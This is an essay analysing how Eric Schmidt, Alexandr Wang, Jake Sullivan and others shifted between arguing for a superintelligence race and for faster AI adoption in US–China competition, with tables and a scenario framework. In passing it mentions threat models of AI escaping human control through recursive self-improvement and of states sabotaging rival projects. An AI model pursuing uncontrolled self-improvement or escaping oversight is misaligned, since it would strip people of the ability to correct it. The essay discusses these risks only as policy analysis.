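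Schmidt was only reporting the three-year figure, so it would be unfair to call him inconsistent for later giving a longer date. But his advice to governments is his own. He said he tells them that they aren't prepared and had "better get organized around it". Urging heads of state to act on a forecast supports it more than reporting it does, even with the caveat that it might be wrong.

Attributing a forecast to a group also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when it fails. In April 2025 Schmidt said that AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human ones within a year. They hadn't by April 2026, when people were still reviewing and releasing the code that AI helped to write. Schmidt was badly wrong if this was his own prediction, and if he was repeating what his friends believed, their mistake should lower his confidence in their other dates. The claim that "the entire world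 will change" can't be shown wrong in the same way because it is too vague to check.

Sadki argues that the timeline's accuracy matters less than the fact that people with hundreds of billions of dollars believe it, because their belief could make it come true. Money can build data centres and attract researchers, but it can't guarantee that AI systems will learn to do AI research on their own, and without that the investors won't get superintelligence.

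The group's date may not have moved much. In *Why are tech oligarchs silently prepping for ‘AI apocalypse’?*, Hohmann describes an interview from around October 2026 in which Schmidt warned that Silicon Valley insiders thought superintelligence could arrive within two years. That would be by late 2028, close to the average Schmidt reported in Paris. But Hohmann is a partisan blogger who is drawn to conspiracy theories, and superintelligence is more specific than a changed world, so the match may be a coincidence.

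### Whether he changed his mind about AGI's arrival

Schmidt changed his mind between 2017 and 2025. In 2017 he thought general AI was still decades away, which implies 2037 at the earliest, but he later expected something similar around 2030. The change is understandable, since eight years had passed, AI had improved far more than most experts expected, and he had already admitted to underestimating it once.

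In the middle of 2025, Schmidt wrote that an AGI future was "beginning to take shape", but his August op-ed said that science had no clear path to an intelligence beyond ours. Farrell, who quoted the op-ed beside the Wall Street Journal piece, reasonably guessed at the time that Schmidt "seems to be coming to" the conclusion that betting on AGI was a mistake.

But the two pieces don't strictly contradict each other. A person can call something likely by 2030 and still say that the date is uncertain. The Journal piece predicted AI as good as the best scientists, while the op-ed's remark about the missing path was about AI that surpasses people. Someone could also expect AGI because AI keeps improving, without knowing which method will produce it.

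On timing, the August op-ed was a large change of emphasis, and it is still hard to reconcile with Schmidt's earlier view that AGI was likely by 2030. He may still have held that view in August, in which case the op-ed left out something its readers would have wanted to know. If he had become less confident, his confidence seems to have returned quickly, because by December he was again writing that AGI could shift the balance of power, and in 2026 he was describing a new intelligence in the process of being born.

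Schmidt's remarks on recursive self-improvement conflict if taken literally. In April 2025 he said that computers were already improving themselves, but in March 2026 he reportedly said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". However, his example in April was a loop in biology, in which AI proposes candidates, a robotic laboratory tests them, and the results go back to the AI. Mukherjee reports that Schmidt called this recursive self-improvement, but it automates experiments and doesn't require the AI to design a better AI.

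If Schmidt meant AI research in March 2026, he was using the term more strictly than he had in April 2025 and hadn't reversed himself. The reported remark that self-improvement was happening in November 2026 doesn't conflict with the March one, since much can change in eight months. The April 2025 remark was careless and misled anyone who took it as evidence about AI research.

### Who is ahead, and what China wants

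Schmidt's statements about whether the United States or China leads are much harder to reconcile. In October 2023 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was ahead. In November 2024 he said at the same forum that it was falling behind in the race to develop more powerful AI, which The Harvard Crimson described as a shift. In May 2025 he and Xu wrote that China was "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, "notably at the A.I. frontier".

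That op-ed is also internally inconsistent. It claims parity, but a few paragraphs later it says that Chinese models are "very close behind" American ones. Its best evidence for parity was that an updated DeepSeek model led on some benchmarks, but only among models that don't reason at length before they answer. That comparison excluded the strongest American models at the time, which were reasoning models.

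By December 2025, Schmidt was describing American laboratories as leading the push for AGI. Chang reports in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* that Schmidt also told a Harvard Kennedy School forum that month that China might fall behind because its companies lacked access to capital. In May 2026, he reportedly said China was about six months behind.

Most of these shifts could reflect real changes in the race, since America's lead might have narrowed in 2024 and widened again in 2025. But in March 2026 Schmidt and Xu wrote that China had been "playing catch-up in AI models" for the past few years. That period includes November 2024, when Schmidt said America was falling behind, and May 2025, when he and Xu said China was level or better. This is the clearest reversal in the record since 2024, because China can't have been both catching up and pulling ahead at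 the frontier, and Schmidt doesn't seem to have acknowledged it.

The conflict matters because Schmidt used each version to argue that America should do more. He said America had to stop assuming it would always lead when he described China as ahead, and he said China was winning in robots when he described it as behind on models. Since he found a reason for alarm in both cases, a reader can't learn much from his statements about whether American policy is working.

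His view of American chip controls is also unclear. At Harvard in 2024 he said the controls had "worked for a while", but that Chinese firms had since built powerful chips of their own. In September 2025 he said the controls had slowed China's AGI ambitions, according to a summary of Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). These statements are compatible if he meant that the controls delayed China and then became less effective, but not if he meant that Chinese chips had fully caught up in 2024 and that a shortage of good chips was still a serious obstacle a year later.

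If the controls slowed China's AGI ambitions, as the Benzinga summary has it, then China had such ambitions, and Beijing might be concentrating on applications partly because it can't get the chips for anything more ambitious. The August op-ed presented this focus as a difference in priorities, which makes China look wiser than America, but a shortage of chips would suggest that China is doing its best with what it has.

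Schmidt's August 2025 op-ed with Xu may also conflict with MAIM. In March, Schmidt and his co-authors had argued that rivals would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence. In the op-ed, he and Xu wrote that China cared much less than America about creating such a system. Both claims can be true, since a government that doesn't want to build a weapon may still fear that its enemy will. But deterrence works only if Washington believes that Beijing takes superintelligence seriously, and the op-ed gave Washington a reason to doubt it. Schmidt never explained why China would risk a war over a data centre if it was more interested in household robots.

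### Open models

Schmidt's advice on open models changed substantially in a short time. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that open weights could help terrorists, and in April 2025 he said that unconstrained models could help produce dangerous pathogens. Mukherjee reports the April remark as a warning about unregulated open-source AI. By December he wanted America to reclaim its leadership in open-source AI, and in March 2026 he and Xu recommended open models for robotics.

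These positions are compatible if he wants developers to publish only models that can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A model that teaches a robot to fold laundry would pass that test. A powerful general model might not, and Chinese companies were giving away general models. To compete with them for users, American developers would have to release something nearly as good, which would bring back the risk he described in April. He changed his emphasis without contradicting himself, but he left out the hard question of how capable a model can be before its developer should keep it private.

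The March 2026 article also recommends joint ventures with Chinese firms, so that Americans can recover lost manufacturing skills. This is fairly consistent with Schmidt's earlier advice, since he had already argued in 2022 for cutting some technological ties with China while keeping others. It also fits with the national-security case for keeping technology away from China, because the know-how would mostly flow from China to America.

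### Whether it matters who is first

The most important conflict is over what a country gains by building the most powerful AI before its rivals. In November 2024 Schmidt said that being first mattered and that a lead of a few months could grow. In December 2025 he wrote that building the most powerful systems "matters little if other nations deploy them more effectively". If a short lead brings permanent dominance, the 2025 claim is false, because rivals with weaker AI could not win by using it well.

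Schmidt could avoid the contradiction by saying that adoption decides the contest until AI can improve itself, and that being first decides it after that. The March 2025 paper is consistent with this position, but he doesn't say in his short articles which period he means. The May 2025 op-ed presents the advantage of fast adopters as a general lesson of history, with no exception for a technology that might improve itself.

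Schmidt's two claims contradict each other as he worded them, but not if each applies to a different period. The dates also don't support calling this a reversal, which would suggest that he left one view for the other. In November 2024 he said that being first matters. In May 2025 he wrote that adoption wins, and in July he described a lead that an opponent might never close. In December he put both ideas into one essay.

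Schmidt has been much more consistent in believing that technological leads reinforce themselves. He applied this idea in 2022 to digital platforms, which attract more users as they grow; in Paris in 2025 to AI; and in March 2026 to robots, which collect data as people use them. He may therefore see adoption as a way to improve AI as well as benefit from it, so the two arguments would seem less opposed to him than to his readers.

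But his own examples cast doubt on this belief. OpenAI had a large head start in users after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many people thought Chinese companies were years behind. By early 2025, as he and Xu pointed out, DeepSeek had produced a cheap competitor that came close to the best American models. If a large user base gave the leader a growing advantage, DeepSeek shouldn't have been able to catch up so fast.

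## Other authors who argued both ways, and some who did not

Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, has also made both arguments, calling for faster adoption and warning about superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, devised a planning method for governments that don't know which argument is right. A reader needs at least two dated statements to tell whether someone has moved from one argument to the other, because a single alarming quotation could come from a person who has said the same thing for years.

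### Alexandr Wang's AI war

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers and the Pentagon. The advertisement pointed readers to a Scale AI letter, *Win the AI War*, which described "a new kind of technological arms race" but didn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

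Most of the letter's five proposals fit the argument for broad adoption. Wang wanted every federal agency to be ready to use AI by 2027. He asked for cheap energy, a review of regulations that affect AI jobs, and safety rules tailored to each use of AI. He also wanted the government to divide its AI spending as leading companies do, with about 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. He claimed that China's government outspent America's about ten to one on putting AI to use.

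Wang had made a similar case to Congress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his testimony that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Scale AI added the export side of the diffusion argument in its advice to the Trump administration, saying that Washington had spent years protecting American technology and done too little to get allies to adopt it.

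In March 2025 Wang co-authored a paper about deterring superintelligence projects. The remark hardest to reconcile with it is one he had made to Semafor in January: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In the March paper, he and his co-authors argued that a country racing at full speed would very probably lose control of its AI, which would make leadership worthless. A government could try to follow both pieces of advice by leading carefully, but it would have to decide what to do when being careful meant losing the lead.

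Wang made both arguments on 1 May 2025 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he urged the Pentagon to deploy AI quickly, with proper testing, because use produces data that improves the next system. He thought this compounding might create "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic". Like Schmidt, he saw wide use as a way to build a lead that grows by itself.

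He also seemed less sure about computing power than he had been in January, when he called it "undeniable" that a country's AI capabilities would depend directly on it. The March paper had called computing power the dominant driver of AI performance. In May, Wang told CSIS that DeepSeek and Alibaba had matched the best American models with far less computing power, so the country with the most chips wouldn't necessarily win. He probably overrated the Chinese models, but he had a good reason to change his emphasis.

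In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang went to lead Meta's AI work. He now runs its Superintelligence Labs. According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

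Wang was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he called AI research far less demanding than that problem. But a computer can check a proof, while AI researchers have to run expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works. Wang himself listed experimentation among the remaining obstacles, along with "plumbing" and know-how specific to each field. He seems to expect AI to overcome these obstacles soon, while Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor think similar ones will slow AI's effects for a long time.

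The Free Press Journal also reports that Wang traced the change in AI to December 2024, when models began to excel at an American mathematics contest for high-school students. His letter to Trump about the "AI war" a month later did not mention this development, which he now considers the most important. He may have recognised its importance only in hindsight, or he may have recognised it at the time and left it out.

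After a backlash, Wang wrote that the path to superintelligence was "not inevitable". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him praising Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for asking all labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. This makes adoption a safety measure, because computing power used to serve customers isn't being used to design the next model.

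The proposal would do little if companies kept buying more chips. A company that halved the share of its computing power devoted to self-improvement, but doubled the total, would still use the same amount for self-improvement. Lichtenberg reports that Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

Wang greatly changed his emphasis and came close to reversing his position on safety. In his letter to Trump, he didn't deny that superintelligence was coming, so his later warning doesn't contradict it. He first ranked safety below leadership, then said that the whole industry must leave its "default path". But the March 2025 paper already contained the same fear of losing control, so if he did reverse himself on safety, he did it within weeks of the advertisement. His November 2026 warning mostly repeated what he had signed 20 months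 earlier.

### Jake Sullivan before and after the White House

Sullivan took both arguments seriously while he was still in office. On 24 October 2024 he presented Biden's national security memorandum on AI to military officers. In that speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said some experts expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with enormous effects before the end of the decade. Others expected a plateau and thought applying existing AI would matter most. He said the government had to be ready for every possibility between the two.

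Sullivan also made the diffusion argument in the speech, warning that America could build the best models and still lose to a rival that deployed AI faster. He compared this to the strongest team losing because nobody had sent it out to play. He argued that safety rules would speed up adoption, because officials are slow to use systems they don't trust, and compared the rules to the safety standards that let early trains run faster.

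Sullivan sounded more alarmed in January 2025, as he prepared to leave office. When he was asked at a press briefing to name the greatest threat to national security, he said that China or Russia would be easy answers but chose AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his "catastrophic" warning that the next few years would decide whether AI led to disaster and whether China or America prevailed.

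The column's most dramatic language comes from its reporters, who wrote of "God-like powers" and of a contest that makes the Manhattan Project "seem tiny". Sullivan himself feared that lethal weapons would become easier to get, that many people would lose their jobs and that misinformation would spread, none of which requires superintelligence. He also said he was "not an AI doomer", and accepted the investor Marc Andreessen's view that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications ran on American systems.

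Later in 2025, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution asked Sullivan how convinced he was that AGI was near. In the episode, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he answered that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for, but he didn't think it was certain even by 2030. He thought America led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security. He had taken nearly the same position in October 2024.

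On the podcast, he said he had trouble with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement and found questions about superintelligence "too imponderable at the moment" to be his focus. Yet a few months later he published an essay asking policymakers to begin by considering whether AI will improve itself into superintelligence.

### Eight possible futures

That essay is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sullivan and Feldman, published in Foreign Affairs on 27 January 2026. Kritik Bakis (2026) later republished it in full. Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. The essay's premise is that confident advice about AI usually depends on unstated assumptions. People who want to put most effort into the frontier tend to assume that rivals can't easily copy a breakthrough, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often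 assume that rivals can.

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and give each two answers. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it eventually hits limits and remains much better at some tasks than others? Will it be easy or hard for a country to catch up after a rival's breakthrough? And is China racing to the frontier, or waiting to imitate what others build? The combinations of answers make eight possible worlds.

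| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls as far as possible, discuss loss of control with China |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, share access selectively |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for attacks that use AI |
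| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others; invest in robotics and exports |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research and industry, push adoption, keep chip controls |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to make AI safe and its benefits widely shared |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Finance American AI abroad and consider releasing safe models openly |
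| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The superintelligence-race framing fits World One best, and the diffusion framing fits Worlds Seven and Eight. The other five combine elements of both. In World Three, for example, superintelligence is possible, but whoever builds it first can't remain the only one to have it for long. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States should still race in that world, because even a short period in which only China had superintelligence would be dangerous.

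To use the framework, officials pick the world they consider most likely and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense in it. They then find ways to prevent or limit the damage in the worlds most dangerous to the United States, even improbable ones. Finally, they check which policies would work in several worlds, which they could undo, and which would do harm if their guess were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that one world was becoming more likely, and the government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight.

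Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to think in probabilities but don't offer any. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30%, the chance that catching up is hard at 40%, and the chance that China is racing at 60%, and treats the three as independent. Even the most likely world, World Seven, then has only about a 25% chance, and World One has about a 7% chance.

The essay favours spreading American AI abroad quickly in Worlds Four, Five, Seven and Eight, which have a combined probability of 66% in this example. It considers a Manhattan Project only in World One. An official with these beliefs would promote exports now and prepare for a crash programme without starting one. An official who thought superintelligence was 90% likely would give much more weight to the top half of the table.

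Sullivan and Feldman think some priorities hold in most of the worlds. In nearly all of them, America needs chips, data centres and electricity, along with robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people and close allies. They would also manage risk, because accidents and misuse are dangerous even if AI stays bounded. They support diffusion too, but the right kind varies. In Worlds Two and Six, they would choose carefully who gets access instead of spreading AI as fast as possible.

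Open models show why it matters whether a policy can be undone. Worlds Three and Seven differ only in whether superintelligence is possible. In World Seven, releasing safe versions of American models could win users from China. In World Three, similar releases could help terrorists or rogue states get extremely dangerous systems. Since a developer can't take back published weights, a government that doesn't know which world it is in should be more careful about open models than about a subsidy it could cancel.

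The three questions also help explain Schmidt's shifts in 2025. In March he and his co-authors treated superintelligence as achievable and doubted that American laboratories could keep a superpower from stealing it, which points to World Three or Four. In August he and Xu said that it was uncertain when AGI would arrive and that China cared much more about applications, which sounds more like World Six or Eight. He had changed his answer about progress, and perhaps about China, without telling readers that his advice depended on these answers.

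The framework handles MAIM less well, because it has no question about whether rivals would sabotage a leading project. Sullivan and Feldman mention protecting data centres from sabotage in World One, and also consider American efforts to stop others from catching up. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the most important fact about a world might be whether China can disable an American project before it succeeds.

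The answers also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China would probably start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so Worlds Two and Four might not last long. An official who multiplies the three probabilities as if they were independent, as in the example above, would overestimate how stable those worlds are.

A bigger weakness is that the essay doesn't say which of its eight worlds its authors expect. Readers can't check whether Sullivan has become more or less convinced that superintelligence is near, and almost any outcome will match one of the eight. Leaving out a forecast is reasonable in a guide for officials, who have to prepare for things they don't expect. But a government can't fund every plan equally, so a former national security adviser's best guess would have been useful.

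Sullivan's record shows no reversal. The range of opinion he described in October 2024 became one of the essay's three questions, and his worry about slow deployment became part of its advice on diffusion. He has also consistently supported cooperation with China. In January 2025 he wanted Trump to work with Xi Jinping on AI. A year later, he argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that it was too risky for either country to race ahead without discussing the dangers with the other.

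### Sam Altman and David Sacks

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a weaker example of a shift than he seems. In August 2025 Romero complained that Altman was "suddenly" calling AGI a poor concept. But Romero also pointed out that Altman had not used the term in his July 2024 Washington Post op-ed about AI and China, which argued that a democratic vision of AI needed to prevail over an authoritarian one.

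Altman's complaint about the term "AGI" also doesn't show that he had become less confident about powerful AI or had come to care more about adoption. Someone might stop talking about AGI because it seems too far away, or because AI already meets some definitions of it and the interesting question is what comes next.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, is harder to classify. Another *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios, from June 2025, quotes his prediction that "the armies of the future are gonna be drones and robots". Such an army would need reliable AI in thousands of machines, but not necessarily superintelligence. The remark is compatible with either argument, so it doesn't establish a position he could later have shifted from.

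### Authors who kept to one argument

Jeffrey Ding made the same general case for adoption in his 2024 book and in December 2025. In between, DeepSeek released R1, coding agents improved and Schmidt changed his emphasis several times. Ding didn't need to respond to any of this, because his theory is about what happens after someone invents a technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor are a better test, because they wrote about AI's capabilities as well as its adoption. Between April 2025 and May 2026 they raised their estimate of what agents could do alone, but they still expected adoption to be slow and did not change their main argument. This was reasonable, because the evidence affected only part of what they believed.

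Leopold Aschenbrenner seems equally consistent on the superintelligence race side, but there is less evidence. He became famous as a forecaster for "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. Transformer reports that he started a hedge fund soon afterwards and that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

These investments suggest that he still expects spending on AI to grow. They don't show that he still expects superintelligence soon or thinks a short lead would be decisive. Shares in chipmakers and power companies could also do well if AI stayed far below superintelligence but every hospital and factory started using it. A later essay restating his forecast would be much better evidence of his current views than his portfolio.

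### Who moved, and when

| Author | Earlier position | Later position | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Deter superintelligence projects, March 2025 | Adoption, May and August 2025; both arguments, December 2025 | Mostly emphasis, with a reversal on whether China had been behind |
| Wang | Win an "AI war", largely through adoption, January 2025 | Superintelligence, March 2025 and November 2026 | Emphasis, and nearly a reversal on safety |
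| Sullivan | Prepare for both possibilities, October 2024 | The same, with a detailed method, January 2026 | None on the main question |
| Altman | Argued about AI and China without the term AGI, July 2024 | Criticised the term, August 2025 | Terminology |
| Ding | Adoption, 2024 | Adoption, December 2025 | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption, April 2025 | Slow adoption despite better agents, May 2026 | None on adoption |

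These authors didn't all move in the same direction. Schmidt went from superintelligence to adoption and partly back. Wang has so far gone from adoption to superintelligence. The two were closest in spring 2025. They published the March paper together, and in May each argued that America had to put AI to use faster.

Schmidt and Wang were furthest apart that August, when Schmidt wrote an op-ed criticising Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI while Wang was leading a superintelligence laboratory there. Altman complained about the term the same month, which helps explain why Romero suspected an industry-wide effort to abandon AGI. But Meta had just spent billions of dollars on a superintelligence project, so the industry as a whole wasn't retreating from the idea.

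A few chosen cases can't show how common such shifts are. Schmidt and Wang attract attention partly because their own statements are so easy to contrast, while an author who publishes the same argument every year gives critics little to write about. To estimate how often people change arguments, a researcher would have to choose the authors before looking at what they said. For example, the researcher could compare the testimony of everyone who spoke to Congress about AI and China in 2024 with what they published over the next two years.

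## What could explain the shifts

Schmidt has said little about why he moved between the two arguments. He may have learned something new about AI or China, or his co-authors may have influenced him. He may also have adjusted his argument to suit his audience or his political and commercial interests. Outsiders can't see his reasons, but they can use dates to rule some out. For example, nothing that happened in August 2025 can explain an op-ed he published that May.

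| Date | Event | What Schmidt argued next |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China begins its AI+ programme | Being first to AGI matters (November 2024) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | States should deter bids for superintelligence (March) |
| Late July 2025 | World AI Conference in Shanghai | Silicon Valley should stop fixating on AGI (August) |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | The same op-ed, 12 days later |
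| Early 2026 | Coding agents improve rapidly | AI isn't yet improving itself; China could win in robots (March) |
| Autumn 2026 | Trump uses "superintelligence" as a word for AI | Companies and countries that don't adapt will fall behind (October) |
| 20 November 2026 | A mathematician claims a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude's help | AI is reportedly improving itself now |

The August op-ed combined two claims that may have different causes. Schmidt and Xu had already argued in May that adoption would decide the contest with China. In August, they added their doubt that AGI was close.

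### New evidence about AI

Disappointment with GPT-5 can't have started Schmidt's turn toward adoption, because he was already making the argument three months earlier. The two may seem linked because many people found the model disappointing and the op-ed appeared less than two weeks after its release.

GPT-5 could still have made Schmidt less confident about AGI. As late as mid-July, he said superintelligence was "coming fast" (Smith, 2025). But the survey that he and Xu quoted in August had been available since March, the month he published *Superintelligence Strategy*. At most, GPT-5 made him take more seriously a doubt that other researchers had already expressed.

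Schmidt's appearances with Peter Diamandis, who hosts the Moonshots podcast, are useful to compare because he had the same host and no co-author each time. He made the "coming fast" remark while promoting their July 2025 conversation. In November he appeared with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and a guest, probably Schmidt, said that real superintelligence would probably need "another algorithmic breakthrough". Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep206 eric schmidt feifei li superintelligence transcript* (2025) doesn't label the speakers, but the host had just put the question to "Eric" and the speaker credits Li with an earlier point. In March 2026, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt told Diamandis that the science for completely human-like agents didn't exist yet.

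He therefore sounded more cautious after August, even when he wasn't writing for a newspaper. This is some evidence, though not strong, that his confidence had really fallen, because someone can expect superintelligence within ten years and also think it needs a breakthrough. He still had faith in AI generally. In December 2025 he told a Harvard audience that the real bubble was in doubting AI, according to the headline of Chang's report.

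The rapid gains of 2026 are a second test of whether Schmidt's choice of argument depended on what AI could do. If it did, he should have gone back to superintelligence as the systems improved. He did notice the improvement. In March he described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test, starts an agent at seven in the evening, and finds the finished work when he gets up. Schmidt said "My God, I'm over" of his own skills and estimated that the same job would have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google.

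Schmidt only partly returned to his position of March 2025. He told Diamandis that people in San Francisco expected superintelligence within two to three years, but he didn't adopt that forecast himself. In the same month, he and Xu published their article on China's lead in robots.

In October, InternetUA summarised an interview in which Schmidt discussed forecasts that AGI would arrive in five to ten years. That range, 2031 to 2036, is later than the "end of the decade" he had given in the Wall Street Journal. He may not share the forecast, since the summary is second-hand and attributes it to "experts". Still, if capability was driving his dates, a year of fast progress should have moved them closer, not further away. In November he reportedly said that recursive self-improvement was under way, but the source is weak, and he had already told an audience in April 2025 that computers were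 improving themselves.

People with excellent access to the technology also drew different conclusions from the same year's developments. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, though he accepted that AI agents were already helping human researchers build new models. A month later, Wang expected AI to automate AI research altogether.

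Wang's case best supports an explanation based on AI capability. He named the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the clearest sign of change, and he posted his warning two days after the mathematician announced it. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited by The Free Press Journal. The proof explains the timing of Wang's post well, but not why he had already signed a paper with a similar warning in March 2025.

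### New evidence about China

DeepSeek's R1 fits the timing of the adoption argument much better than GPT-5 does. R1 came out in January 2025, and Schmidt responded that month with an op-ed in the Washington Post, according to Fortune (2025). By May he and Xu were warning that free Chinese models were winning users around the world.

R1 was also a good reason to care more about adoption, which matters more when rivals have similar models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) estimates that Chinese open-source models now account for a third of global language model use, up from almost nothing in late 2024. Someone who had expected American companies to keep a large lead would have been right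 to reconsider.

*Superintelligence Strategy* complicates this explanation because it came out in March, after R1 and before the May op-ed. Long papers take time to write, so Schmidt and his co-authors may have settled most of the argument before January. But that doesn't explain his talks in April and July, when he had known about R1 for months and was still telling audiences about superintelligence.

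The AI+ programme explains Schmidt's shift less well. Schmidt and Xu say the programme began in 2024, so if it alone had changed his mind, he should have been making the adoption argument before the March paper. More likely, he already knew about the programme and gave it more weight after R1 showed that Chinese companies could build competitive models.

The World AI Conference might explain some of what was new in the August op-ed. It took place after the July podcast and before the op-ed, and it supplied the scene of grandparents and children admiring robots. It came too late to explain the May op-ed. The conference also gave a selective view of China, because a visitor to an AI exhibition would see the enthusiasts. Ngai and Leung write that large Chinese companies, especially state-owned ones, value headcount and resist automation, and that China's software market is only about a quarter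 the size of America's.

Schmidt gave China as a reason for his shift at the All-In Summit in September 2025, when he said he had misjudged what it was competing for. His account could be wrong or self-serving, but it fits the dates reasonably well. He didn't say when he realised his mistake, but his argument in May suggests it was well before the Shanghai conference.

### Co-authors and audiences

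Neither GPT-5 nor China explains why Schmidt went back and forth so quickly. His co-authors and audiences changed just as often, so they might.

| Date | Text or talk | Co-authors | Audience | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Wang | Officials and security specialists | Superintelligence |
| April 2025 | Talk at his think tank's event | None | Policy specialists | Superintelligence |
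| May 2025 | New York Times | Xu | Newspaper readers | Adoption |
| July 2025 | Paris summit and Moonshots | None | Business and technology | Superintelligence |
| August 2025 | New York Times | Xu | Newspaper readers | Adoption, with doubts about AGI |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | None | Business and technology | Mostly adoption |
| December 2025 | TIME | None | Magazine readers | Both |
| March 2026 | Talk with Diamandis | None | Business and technology | Superintelligence, cautiously |
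| March 2026 | TIME | Xu | Magazine readers | Adoption of robots |

Schmidt's co-authors may explain part of his shift, but probably not all of it. All three pieces he wrote with Xu argue for adoption, while the one he wrote with Hendrycks and Wang is about superintelligence. But he also argued for adoption on his own, at the All-In Summit in September 2025 and in a TIME essay that December.

Xu also works for Schmidt, so she is unlikely to have talked him into publishing something he didn't believe. More plausibly, he chooses co-authors to suit the subject. He might ask his China researcher to help with an article on China and an AI safety specialist to help with one on superintelligence. In that case, his choice of co-author reflects what he already wanted to write about. Xu could still have influenced the details, such as how much weight the August op-ed gave to Chinese consumer apps.

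Audience is a weaker explanation. Wall Street Journal readers read about AGI arriving by the end of the decade, and the technology crowd at the All-In Summit heard a warning about Chinese apps. It would seem more natural to offer newspaper readers hospitals and appliances, podcast listeners bold predictions, and security specialists deterrence. He made both arguments in the TIME essay he wrote alone but concentrated on robots in his TIME article with Xu. Two articles are far too few to separate the effect of a co-author from that of a subject, but they show that the magazine didn't determine which argument he made.

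Schmidt adapts to his listeners. In May 2026, University of Arizona graduates booed him when he compared AI to earlier technological revolutions. He called their fears about jobs and the future "rational" and urged them to help shape AI, according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*. The reported passages mention neither superintelligence nor China. Nuclear deterrence is an unusual topic for a graduation speech, so the absence of these subjects reflects the occasion more than a change of view.

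Some of Schmidt's apparent change of mind may also be due to other people choosing the topic. A podcast guest answers the host's questions, and Diamandis named his July episode after artificial superintelligence.

### Political and commercial incentives

Companies clearly invoke competition with China when lobbying the government. A Transformer article, based on a forthcoming study by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces this through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to senators about the misuse of Facebook users' data when he told them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government.

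The article also describes how Scale AI and the defence software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

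Case histories like these show that companies made the argument and later got contracts, but not that the argument won the contracts. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved. The researchers also went looking for uses of the China argument, so we can't use their examples to estimate how often companies get contracts or lighter rules without it. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the think tanks it says influenced Biden's policy, which may bias its account.

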